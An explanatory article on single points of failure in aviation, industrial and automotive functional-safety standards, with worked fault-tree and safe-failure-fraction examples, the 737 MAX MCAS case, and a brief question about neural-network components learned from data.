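# Single points of failure in functional-safety standards (ARP4754, ARP4761, IEC 61508, ISO 26262) and what the rules mean for AI components

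## What functional-safety standards ask of a system

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection equipment working correctly or failing harmlessly. IEC (2022), an introduction by the International Electrotechnical Commission, says it depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". For example, a light curtain that cuts a saw's motor when a hand crosses the beam provides functional safety, because it protects the operator only if a sensor, some logic and a switch all work. A steel guard over the blade also protects the operator, but it doesn't involve functional safety.

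Engineers in three industries work from four main documents: ARP4754 and ARP4761 for civil aircraft, IEC 61508 for industrial plant and machinery, and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. All four assume that parts will break and designers will make mistakes. Much of their content concerns the single point of failure, an element whose failure alone leads to a dangerous outcome.

The example here is a car that brakes by itself when a collision is near. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing, a computer decides whether to brake, and an actuator applies the brakes. Safety systems in chemical plants have the same three parts. HSE's *Functional safety*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition and final elements, such as valves, that bring the plant to a safe state.

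### Faults, errors and failures

A fault is a defect, such as a cracked solder joint in the radar or a wrong constant in the computer's program. An error is a wrong internal state, such as the computer holding a distance of 80 metres when the true distance is 30. A failure is the loss or malfunction of the function itself, as when the car does not brake for the obstacle or brakes hard on an empty road. A fault can remain in a system for years without producing an error, and an error can disappear before it causes a failure.

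Aircraft engineers use the word "error" differently. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on its main system-safety rule, defines an error as a mistake by flight crew, maintenance staff or developers. An error may cause a failure but does not count as one. A car engineer would therefore call the false reading of 80 metres an error, while an aircraft engineer would use the word for the programmer's mistake that caused it.

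Failures also differ in origin. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, separates random hardware failures, which come from wear and tear at unpredictable times, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification and design. Wear can crack a solder joint in one car after six years while the same joint holds in another. A wrong constant in the software causes systematic failures, because every car with that release will misjudge the distance whenever the same conditions recur.

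Redundancy is the oldest remedy for random failures. The FAA defines it as more than one *independent* means of performing a function. Two radars that share one fuse don't meet this definition, because a blown fuse would disable both.

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by moving to a state that does no harm. If a car has an attentive driver, its braking function can detect that its radar has failed, switch itself off and light a warning lamp. A fail-operational system must keep working after a failure, at least for a while. A driverless car at motorway speed needs fail-operational brakes because nobody is there to take over. Aviation uses "fail-safe" more broadly, for a design approach in which the manufacturer assumes that single failures will happen and combines backups, physical separation, warnings and other techniques until the consequences are acceptable. Because an aircraft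 cannot stop in mid-air, much of what aviation engineers call fail-safe would be called fail-operational in a car.

All the standards cover latent failures in some form. A latent failure is one that no person or system detects when it occurs. Suppose the car's backup brake actuator has seized. The driver notices nothing because the main actuator still works, but if the main actuator also fails, the car will have no automatic braking.

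### The four documents and their legal standing

SAE International, an engineering society that publishes standards for aircraft and cars, issued the current editions of both aviation documents on 20 December 2023. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (SAE International, 2023) covers how a manufacturer develops an aircraft and its systems, from the first requirements to the proof that the design meets them. Separate documents, DO-178C and DO-254, cover software and electronic hardware. *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (SAE International, 2023) gives the methods for finding out what can fail, and how badly. Both have European equivalents, ED-79B and ED-135, which the standards body EUROCAE developed jointly with SAE over about a decade (EUROCAE, 2023). ED-79B is still the current edition, and EUROCAE's *New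 Publication* (2026) announced a notice that clarifies passages in it that could be misread.

ARP4754 and ARP4761 are Aerospace Recommended Practices, not law. A manufacturer may propose another method but has to persuade the regulator that it is as good. In the United States, the binding regulation for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness rules, and the FAA accepts the methods in ARP4754 and ARP4761, correctly applied, for showing compliance with it. The FAA's circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which is not mandatory, recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A, as an acceptable method. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) now links that circular to the required aspects of ARP4754B. In Europe, *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a non-binding memorandum from the EU's aviation safety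 agency, EASA, names ED-79B as the standard that the agency currently recognises as an acceptable means of compliance for large aeroplanes, large helicopters and turbine engines, among other products.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The second edition, now in force, replaced the 1998 original. Committees base standards for particular industries on it, and engineers apply it directly where no such standard exists (IEC, 2010). Its seven parts include one on systems and hardware, one on software and one with worked methods for setting integrity levels. The approval vote on a third edition ended on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and *Standards Development*, from the British industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

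IEC 61508 is voluntary, but a company that ignores it takes a risk. HSE calls it the "general benchmark of good practice", so a British plant operator can expect an inspector to compare the plant with it. However, *EN/IEC 61508*, a page by the German safety-equipment maker Pilz, explains that the EU has not listed the standard in its Official Journal. Compliance therefore brings no "presumption of conformity", which means that a product that follows a listed standard legally counts as meeting the matching EU requirements.

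ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its second edition dates from 2018. IEC 61508 was written with a plant in mind, where a separate protection system keeps a process safe. In a car, the same computer often both controls the vehicle and keeps it safe. Cars are also built by the hundred thousand, and the person best placed to prevent an accident when something fails is an ordinary driver. ISO 26262 is also voluntary, but carmakers commonly require it in their contracts with suppliers.

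### From hazard to evidence

The standards differ far more in vocabulary than in the basic sequence of steps they set out. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, lists the usual steps: analyse the hazards, assess the risk of each, develop mitigations, write safety requirements, design the system, verify and validate it, maintain and monitor it, and document the whole process.

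The hazard analysis for the braking function identifies at least two dangers. The car may fail to brake for an obstacle, or it may brake hard for no reason while a lorry follows close behind. Engineers using ISO 26262 rate each danger on three factors: how severe the injuries would be (severity, S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters (exposure, E1 to E4), and how well the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to avoid). The highest class on all three gives ASIL D, the most demanding automotive safety integrity level. Each step down on any factor lowers the result by one level, through C and B to A. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

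If the engineers judge that unnecessary hard braking on a motorway could kill (S3), that the driving situation arises on most trips (E4), and that drivers behind could usually still react (C2), the hazard is rated ASIL C. The missed obstacle may be rated much lower, because an attentive driver should already be braking. Without a driver, controllability drops to its worst class, which pushes the rating for the missed obstacle towards ASIL D even if the radar, computer and brakes are unchanged.

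IEC 61508 sets the safety integrity level (SIL) of a safety function according to how much risk the function has to remove. If a process would become dangerous once a year without protection, and the operator can tolerate one accident in 2,000 years, the protection may fail on no more than one demand in 2,000. That is a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in the band for SIL 3.

The FAA sorts aircraft failure conditions into five classes by the severity of their outcome: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic condition means multiple fatalities and usually the loss of the aeroplane. The class determines how rare the condition must be and guides the development assurance level (DAL) of the function that could cause it.

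Engineers derive checkable requirements from the level. For the braking function, one requirement might be that the computer never commands full braking unless two measurements agree. Engineers then design to the requirements and collect evidence for both validation and verification. EASA defines validation as the determination that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification as the evaluation of whether the implementation meets them. A car can pass verification and still be dangerous if its requirements leave something out, such as how it should respond to motorcycles.

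### Three scales that do not convert

| Scale | Levels, least to most demanding | What sets the level | Numerical limits on random failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAL (aviation) | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of the failure condition, from no safety effect (E) to catastrophic (A) | Attached to the failure condition, not to the DAL: on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less for major, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous, 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic |
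| SIL (industry) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Risk reduction that the safety function must deliver | For functions that act rarely, probability of failure on demand below 10⁻¹ (SIL 1) to below 10⁻⁴ (SIL 4); for frequent or continuous use, below 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour |
| ASIL (cars) | A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure and controllability together | None for A; below 10⁻⁷ per hour for B (a recommendation) and C; below 10⁻⁸ for D |

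The widely circulated informal charts that line up the SIL, ASIL and DAL scales are misleading. ASIL D's numerical target alone would place it beside SIL 4, yet the charts usually pair it with SIL 3. An ASIL takes into account the driver's chance of avoiding the accident, which the aviation scale does not. A DAL grades the rigour of development and sets no failure rate. Even within aviation, the same severity can lead to different levels. EASA notes that in the new class of vertical take-off aircraft, a function contributing to a catastrophic condition may receive level A, B or C, depending on the aircraft's category. A supplier therefore cannot relabel a SIL 3 brake controller for a car or an aeroplane, and must start the assessment again from the hazards of the new vehicle.

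### Limits for chance, rigour for mistakes

All four documents combine two kinds of requirement. The first sets numerical limits on random hardware failures. Manufacturers can measure the rates at which parts wear out, so an engineer can add up the rates for the radar, computer and actuator, account for redundancy and self-tests, and compare the total with the target.

The aviation targets are easier to understand when applied to a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 50,000 hours in their lives, the fleet flies 50 million hours in total. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour would occur about 500 times, or once for every two aircraft. At 10⁻⁷ it would occur about five times. At 10⁻⁹ the expected number is 0.05, which fits the FAA's description of an "extremely improbable" condition as one that nobody anticipates on any aircraft of the type. But the agency treats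 a calculation that meets the target as "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence. It also considers it infeasible, for now, to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews and mechanics.

Design mistakes are similarly hard to quantify. The wrong constant in the braking program does not wear out, and tests cannot measure its failure rate per hour. It is wrong from the first day and does harm whenever certain inputs occur. Engineers can find such mistakes in simple equipment by testing every case, so EASA exempts fully verifiable mechanical systems from development assurance. Software in a modern aircraft or car has far too many possible states to test them all.

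The standards address design mistakes by requiring a rigorous development process. The aviation term is development assurance, meaning planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their mistakes. Higher levels require more work. Under DO-178C, tests of level C software must execute every statement in the program. At level B they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must show that each individual condition in a decision can change its outcome. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 contain tables of techniques, from coding rules to independent reviews, with stronger recommendations as the SIL or ASIL rises. None of this measures how many mistakes remain. Concluding that careful work has left few mistakes is an engineering judgement, and it depends heavily on having a written requirement against which to check each part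 of the design.

Instead of the radar, the braking function could use a camera and a neural network trained on labelled images to recognise pedestrians. The network might then fail to recognise a person pushing a bicycle even though every transistor works, and the calculation of random failures would not cover this error. The program may also run as its developers intended, because the network learned what to recognise from training examples rather than written rules. The National Academies point out that data cannot cover every combination of inputs, so a specification by data is always incomplete. The braking function still has a sensor, a computer and an actuator, but one of them can now be wrong with nothing broken. Can the rules against single points of failure still prevent dangerous failures when one element is learned from data?

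## Aviation: no single failure may be catastrophic

Of the three industries, civil aviation has the most direct rule against single points of failure. Section 25.1309(b)(1) of the US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes requires the manufacturer to show that each catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable (on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less) and does not result from a single failure.

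The FAA's final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), added the second requirement to the regulation and took effect on 26 September 2024. The earlier wording, which LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations* reproduces, contains a probability requirement but does not mention single failures. The agency had already held for decades, including in its 1988 guidance, that a condition arising from one failure could not, in general, count as extremely improbable. The European rule for large aeroplanes also had a matching clause before the FAA added its own.

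### Two separate tests

A design can meet the numerical limit but break the single-failure rule, or the reverse. Suppose an aircraft would crash if one particular valve jammed, and the valve jams once in ten billion flight hours (10⁻¹⁰ per hour). That is a tenth of the numerical limit, but the design is unacceptable because one failure is enough to cause a crash. Now suppose the aircraft would crash only if two independent computers failed on the same one-hour flight, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. No single failure is catastrophic, but the probability of losing both is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit.

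The ban on single failures comes from aviation's fail-safe design concept. The FAA tells engineers to assume that any single element, component or connection fails during any one flight, "regardless of its probability". They then work out the consequences, including further failures on the same flight. The agency lists eleven techniques for keeping the outcome acceptable and says that using only one is seldom enough. A second hydraulic system, for instance, helps little if the burst pipe that drains the first also drains the second.

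Assuming that the valve fails also protects the assessment from bad data. The FAA acknowledges that component failure rates are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, so it accepts a calculated result up to three times the 10⁻⁹ limit as "on the order of" that limit. The valve's rate of 10⁻¹⁰ could be wrong by a factor of a thousand if the manufacturer has misjudged how the valve wears. A design that survives a jammed valve depends less on that estimate.

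The single-failure ban applies only to catastrophic conditions. A single failure may cause a hazardous or major condition if that condition stays within the probability limit for its class. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on the class that engineers assign to the condition at the start of a project.

### What counts as one failure

The FAA defines a single failure as any failure, or any set of failures, "that cannot be shown to be independent from each other". If one broken connector cuts power to two computers, the loss of both counts as a single failure. The definition puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. If its engineers cannot demonstrate that two channels fail independently, they have to assume that both fail at once, so the second channel does not help them pass the single-failure test.

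During the rulemaking, the aircraft maker Bombardier objected that most single failures affect a single part, and it proposed a definition based on one occurrence in one component. The FAA refused because it wants manufacturers to treat a shared failure of several parts as one failure. Canada's regulator asked how the definition applied to outside events such as bird strikes, which are not failures of the aircraft. The FAA replied that engineers can assume such an event happens, without assigning it a probability, and examine its effect on the systems. Design mistakes can also destroy independence, because one wrong requirement may put the same defect into both channels. Engineers look for such links with a separate method called common mode analysis.

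A manufacturer cannot usually excuse a single failure by arguing that it would be catastrophic only in bad weather. Crosswinds above 20 knots at take-off or landing, for example, have an accepted probability of between 3 × 10⁻³ and 10⁻² per flight, so an airline would meet them every week. The FAA makes an exception for outside conditions that are extremely remote on their own or lie beyond the normal flight envelope. In limited cases it also accepts a protection system without a backup, such as the equipment that detects and puts out cargo-hold fires, which occur on about one flight in 25 million.

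Some failures are exempt from the rule because other regulations cover them. These include jammed flight controls, for which the FAA considers numerical probabilities impractical, and engine rotors that burst and throw fragments through the casing.

Under a narrower exception, a manufacturer may leave out a failure that is "not foreseeable". Any knowledgeable and experienced person would have to conclude, without reservation, that it would not happen, except possibly as part of an unrelated failure that would itself be catastrophic. The FAA forbids probabilistic methods here, so an engineer may argue from physics that a thick steel fitting will not fail, but not from a failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour. For most load-bearing parts inside systems, complying with the rules on metal fatigue is not enough either, because such parts can break for other reasons.

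Wear is one of those reasons. In January 2000 an MD-83 airliner crashed into the Pacific off California after the jackscrew assembly that moved its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, failed in flight. According to the FAA's 2022 proposal for the new rule, investigators traced the failure to excessive wear from insufficient lubrication and recommended that manufacturers address wear fully so that, as far as possible, such failures would not be catastrophic. Engineers who call a failure unforeseeable are therefore also relying on mechanics to maintain the part for decades as its designers intended.

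### Where the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from

The numerical limit dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. In an appendix on its history, the FAA describes how Britain's civil aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. On that basis the systems of a new aircraft should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so the British assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

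10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it judges the safety achieved in service acceptable. The figure of 100 was an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, their combined probability would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times what the British set out to allow. From the beginning, the British also barred any single failure from causing a catastrophe, whatever its probability.

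Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, twenty times what the fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example would fly. Engineers instead calculate the probability by multiplying the failure rates of parts, which is valid only if the parts fail independently. The FAA describes the numbers as tools for hazards that are "statistically controllable", not as accident-rate goals or expectations. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur.

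Engineers normally calculate the average probability of a failure condition per flight hour by dividing its probability on a typical flight by the length of that flight. This understates the risk of a failure that matters only during landing. If its probability is 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight and the flight lasts eight hours, the average is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit, although seven and a half of those hours carried no risk. For such failures, the FAA has manufacturers divide by one hour whatever the length of the flight. The result is then 4 × 10⁻⁹, which exceeds the limit.

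### From functions to parts and back

ARP4761A describes the methods manufacturers use to show that they have met these requirements. Manufacturers can apply these methods, for example, to a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft on the runway.

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and work out what would happen if each one were lost or malfunctioned. For example, a thrust reverser that fails to deploy after landing lengthens the stopping distance, and one that deploys in the air may make the aircraft uncontrollable. The aircraft-level assessment doesn't depend on the design, so engineers can start it before they choose any components. They must also consider functions together, because the FAA warns that conditions rated minor or major individually can be hazardous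 or catastrophic in combination.

A failure's severity is a matter of judgement and can change with the aircraft. Before 1991, incidents in service suggested that a thrust reverser deploying in flight at high power would not be catastrophic. In May 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 went out of control after a reverser deployed this way. Experience with older aircraft no longer applied. The FAA explains that modern engines are larger and sit close to the wing and ahead of it, so reversed thrust can disrupt the airflow over the wing and destroy its lift.

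In the preliminary system safety assessment, engineers check a proposed design against the hazards before it is built, and derive requirements for its parts. Their main tool is the fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top and work down to the failures that could cause it, using OR where any one failure is enough and AND where all must occur. A cut set is a combination of failures that produces the failure condition. It is minimal if every failure in it is necessary, and its order is the number of failures it contains, so a minimal cut set of order one is a single point of failure.

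Consider a simplified reverser with invented numbers. A control unit deploys it by opening a hydraulic valve and releasing a lock. Three failures matter on a one-hour flight:

- C: the control unit sends the deploy command by mistake, with probability 10⁻⁶.
- V: the valve opens without a command, with probability 10⁻⁵.
- L: the lock fails open, with probability 10⁻⁵.

The reverser deploys in flight if C occurs, because the command both opens the valve and releases the lock. It also deploys if V and L occur together. The top event is therefore C OR (V AND L), and the minimal cut sets are {C} and {V, L}. The combination {C, V} also causes deployment, but it is not minimal because C alone is sufficient.

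A much better control unit would bring the total below 10⁻⁹, but {C} would still have order one, so the engineers have to change the structure of the design. They can add a second lock that the control unit cannot release, with a separate circuit that opens the lock only when a sensor detects weight on the wheels. Let S be the failure of this lock to hold, with probability 10⁻⁵. The top event becomes S AND (C OR (V AND L)), which expands to (S AND C) OR (S AND V AND L).

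| Design | Minimal cut sets | Probability per flight hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lock | {C}, {V, L} | 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻¹⁰, about 10⁻⁶ | Fails both tests |
| One lock, better control unit (C = 10⁻¹⁰) | {C}, {V, L} | 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Meets the number, fails the single-failure test |
| Two locks, original control unit | {C, S}, {V, L, S} | 10⁻¹¹ + 10⁻¹⁵, about 10⁻¹¹ | Passes both tests if the failures are independent |

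The design with two locks uses the cheaper control unit and still has the lowest probability. After the Lauda Air accident, an industry working group similarly found that redundant locks on real aircraft, combined with stricter design and maintenance assessments, could be as safe as meeting the existing requirement that the aircraft stay controllable with a reverser deployed.

The last row of the table depends on two assumptions that the fault tree cannot confirm. The first is that a person or system checks the locks before each flight, since a lock that had been broken unnoticed for months would make S far more probable. The second is that the failures are independent. If a single damaged cable could carry current to both the control unit's output and the second lock, the cable would be a new order-one cut set, and the fault tree would include it only if an engineer had thought of it.

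Engineers then work in the opposite direction with a failure modes and effects analysis. They list the ways each part can fail and trace each failure up to its effect on the system and the aircraft. The results supply the fault tree with failure modes and rates, and may reveal a route to the top event that the engineers had missed. However, the FAA considers it infeasible to do this for every part inside modern microcircuits, so engineers often analyse blocks by function and compensate with pessimistic assumptions, such as treating every failure of a block as dangerous. They also tend to record only the dominant failure modes and leave out obscure ones. The FAA's example of an obscure one is an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which can defeat the monitor meant to catch the fault.

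The system safety assessment comes last for each system. Engineers repeat the analysis on the finished design, using the real parts and measured failure rates, and verify that the design meets the requirements set earlier. An aircraft safety assessment then combines the results for all systems, because a failure that is harmless on its own may cause harm when another system is already degraded.

### How severity sets the level of rigour

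A wrong constant in a program has no failure rate to enter in a fault tree, which deals with parts that break. ARP4754B therefore also uses the severity from the functional hazard assessment to set the development assurance level. Each of the five severity classes has its own level, so a function whose worst failure condition is major receives level C. Engineers then assign levels to the software and electronic hardware that carry out the function, and under certain conditions may choose lower levels where independent elements share the task.

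A function's most severe failure condition determines its initial development assurance level. A manufacturer might rate the thrust reverser's failure to deploy on the runway as minor, but deployment in flight is catastrophic, so control of the reverser starts at level A.

The severity classification of a failure condition determines its permitted probability, whether the single-failure ban applies, how rigorous development must be and how deep the analysis must go. The FAA normally expects a detailed safety analysis for each hazardous or catastrophic condition. For a major condition, it may accept a design review and a good service record if the system resembles one already flying. Classifying a condition too low relaxes all of these requirements together.

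### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, in redesigned casings that tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and if it grows too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this tendency by turning the horizontal stabiliser to bring the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, describes MCAS as first delivered. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle measured by either of two sensors exceeded a threshold, so a false reading from one sensor could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control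 wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one from the start of the flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered each push until the last few, which they countered only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. That crew apparently switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but the stabiliser was already out of position and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight recorder indicates that the electric trim was on again half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more,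 and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing had considered the possibility of MCAS operating when it should not, including movement of the stabiliser to the full extent that the software allowed. It classified this as major for normal flight. The NTSB lists four assumptions behind its assessments:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could override it with the ordinary controls.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
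- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the forces on the control column.
- They would follow the emergency procedure they had learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's requirements and guidance at the time.

Boeing tested the classification with pilots in a simulator, but did not simulate the sensor fault that would set off MCAS. Its engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose drop. They did not experience the other effects of a real sensor fault, which were the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The fault occurred on the two accident flights and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight.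 The three crews responded in different ways, none of which matched the assumptions. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight switched off the trim only after several MCAS movements, and landed safely.

In the fault tree for "MCAS moves the stabiliser when it should not", a single sensor reading too high was an order-one cut set. If the event had been classified as catastrophic, this cut set would have forced a redesign, as {C} did for the reverser. Under a major classification, the engineers had to show only that the event was rare enough, and a design with a single sensor could meet that requirement. The mistake was in the classification, the first step of the process, so the engineers could carry out the later steps correctly and still approve the design.

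The NTSB concluded from the preliminary accident reports that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. None of its seven recommendations concerns the number of sensors, but the journalist Shepardson (2019) reported that Boeing itself was revising the software so that MCAS would take input from both sensors, with additional safeguards. Disagreement between two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but it is a reason to withhold the MCAS command.

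Congress responded in 2020 with a law requiring manufacturers to base assessments of significant design changes on realistic pilot response times. Crew action should not replace sound design. If a manufacturer does rely on it, the FAA now expects the manufacturer to verify that the system actually gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. If pilots might not respond this way, the manufacturer must consider the consequences and which tasks or systems to change.

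Specialists still make the final judgement in these checks, sometimes backed by simulator or flight tests, because the agency has no accepted way to calculate how often crews will err. If the warnings seem recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the pilots' response as successful. A manufacturer can therefore still rely on expected crew action to classify a failure condition as less than catastrophic, which exempts that condition from the ban on single failures.

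## IEC 61508: trading redundancy against self-diagnosis

IEC 61508 allows designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, which aviation rules ban, but it limits the safety integrity level (SIL) that designers may claim for them. For example, an operator may protect a plant with one sensor, one controller and one valve, even if the failure of any one of them could kill people. Designers can raise the SIL limit by adding redundant equipment, or by choosing equipment that fails safely or detects more of its own faults.

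The equipment maker ABB lists three conditions for reaching a SIL. The calculated rate of random failures must meet a target, the architecture must satisfy separate limits, and the function must have enough systematic capability, a grade for protection against design mistakes.

### Targets for random failures

The target depends on how often the function has to act. A valve that shuts off the feed to a chemical reactor when the pressure climbs too high may act less than once a year. It works in low-demand mode, so engineers calculate the average probability that it fails when needed. An interlock that stops a factory robot whenever someone opens the gate to its cage acts many times a day, so it works in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the safety function is part of normal operation. For high-demand and continuous modes, engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

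| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | Low demand: risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | Above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | Above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | Above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
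| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | Above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (The 61508 Association, 2024) lists risk reduction factors beside the probabilities of failure on demand. Each factor is the reciprocal of the probability, so a valve that fails on one demand in 200 makes the accident 200 times rarer than the demand. The hourly limits are 10,000 times smaller than the probabilities, and a year has 8,760 hours, so a SIL 3 interlock may fail dangerously at most about once in 1,100 years.

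A calculated failure probability can fall within the required SIL band and still be too high. The plant in the earlier example needed a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴. A design calculated at 9 × 10⁻⁴ is also in the SIL 3 band, but it would allow almost twice as many accidents as the operator can tolerate. *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) tells engineers to compare the result with the original risk reduction target rather than the edge of the band.

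### Fault tolerance and failure classes

The limits on architecture depend on two properties of the equipment. The first is hardware fault tolerance. A tolerance of N means that N + 1 faults could cause the loss of the safety function, so a single controller has a tolerance of 0. Two controllers have a tolerance of 1 if either can stop the robot alone, but 0 if both must agree to stop it, because one failed controller can then block the stop. Three controllers that decide by majority have a tolerance of 1.

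IEC (1999), the final draft of the first edition's hardware part, contains the rules for counting fault tolerance. Engineers cannot count diagnostics towards it. If one fault directly leads to others, they all count as a single fault. Engineers can exclude a fault that is very unlikely in relation to the required integrity, such as a break in an actuator's mechanical linkage, if they justify and document the decision. The FAA is stricter about such exclusions, since it doesn't let manufacturers use probabilities to argue that a failure is unforeseeable.

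The other property is the safe failure fraction. To calculate it, engineers first sort the equipment's failures into four classes, each with its own rate, written λ. A safe failure tends to trigger the safety function needlessly, while a dangerous one prevents it from acting. A detected failure is one that automatic self-tests reveal. An undetected failure stays hidden until a periodic proof test or a real demand. The robot's controller could have failures in all four classes:

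| | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | λSD: an input wrongly reads "gate open", and a self-test reports it | λSU: an output drops out and the robot stops for no apparent reason |
| Dangerous | λDD: an output sticks on, a test pulse reveals it and the controller cuts the motor's power | λDU: an output sticks on in a way the test pulse misses, so the robot keeps moving when the gate opens |

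With λS as the sum of the two safe rates, the formula is:

Safe failure fraction = (λS + λDD) ÷ (λS + λDD + λDU)

The formula groups detected dangerous failures with safe ones because the system can respond to them before anyone gets hurt. Mary Ann Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (2026), a compendium for engineering students in Norway, explains that engineers may count a detected failure this way only if the system goes to its safe state on detecting it, or if someone fixes it quickly compared with the time available to deal with the hazard.

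Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect. Safe failure fraction also gives credit for failures that lead to the safe state without any diagnosis, according to *Understanding Safe Failure Fraction*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices.

### The Route 1H limits

IEC 61508 offers two ways to find the highest SIL allowed for a hardware architecture, Route 1H and Route 2H. Route 1H uses fault tolerance, safe failure fraction and whether the equipment is type A or type B. Type A equipment has well-defined failure modes, fully predictable behaviour under fault conditions and enough dependable failure data from the field. Equipment is type B if even one component falls short on any of these points. Valves and simple switches are usually type A. Controllers and smart sensors are usually type B, because nobody can be certain of having listed every way a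 processor and its software might fail.

For type B equipment, the limits are:

| Safe failure fraction | Fault tolerance 0 | Fault tolerance 1 | Fault tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | No SIL | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Type A equipment may claim one level higher in the first three rows, up to SIL 4, and the same levels in the last row.

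In most of the table, adding one unit of fault tolerance raises the SIL limit by one level, and so does moving up one band of safe failure fraction, so a designer can trade redundancy against self-diagnosis. For example, a SIL 2 function can use two controllers, each with a safe failure fraction of 70%, or one controller with 95%. A single point of failure may carry a SIL 3 function if no more than 1% of its failures are both dangerous and undetected, but SIL 4 always requires redundancy.

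These limits apply even when a purely mathematical approach would support a higher SIL. Lundteigen compares them to "brake pads" on trust in the calculations, because optimistic failure rates can make a design that is too simple look adequate. Lundteigen and Rausand add that the calculations cover only random hardware failures and usually omit software failures, and that analysts may overlook failure modes. The certification company exida defends the tables on similar grounds in *Back to Basics 15 Architectural Constraints*, arguing that without them a supplier could claim that one set of equipment had reduced a risk by seven orders of magnitude.

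### A worked example

Suppose the robot's controller has the following invented failure rates, per billion hours:

- Safe failures, detected or not: 500
- Dangerous detected failures: 420
- Dangerous undetected failures: 80

Its safe failure fraction is (500 + 420) ÷ 1,000 = 92%. Its diagnostic coverage is lower, at 420 ÷ 500 = 84%.

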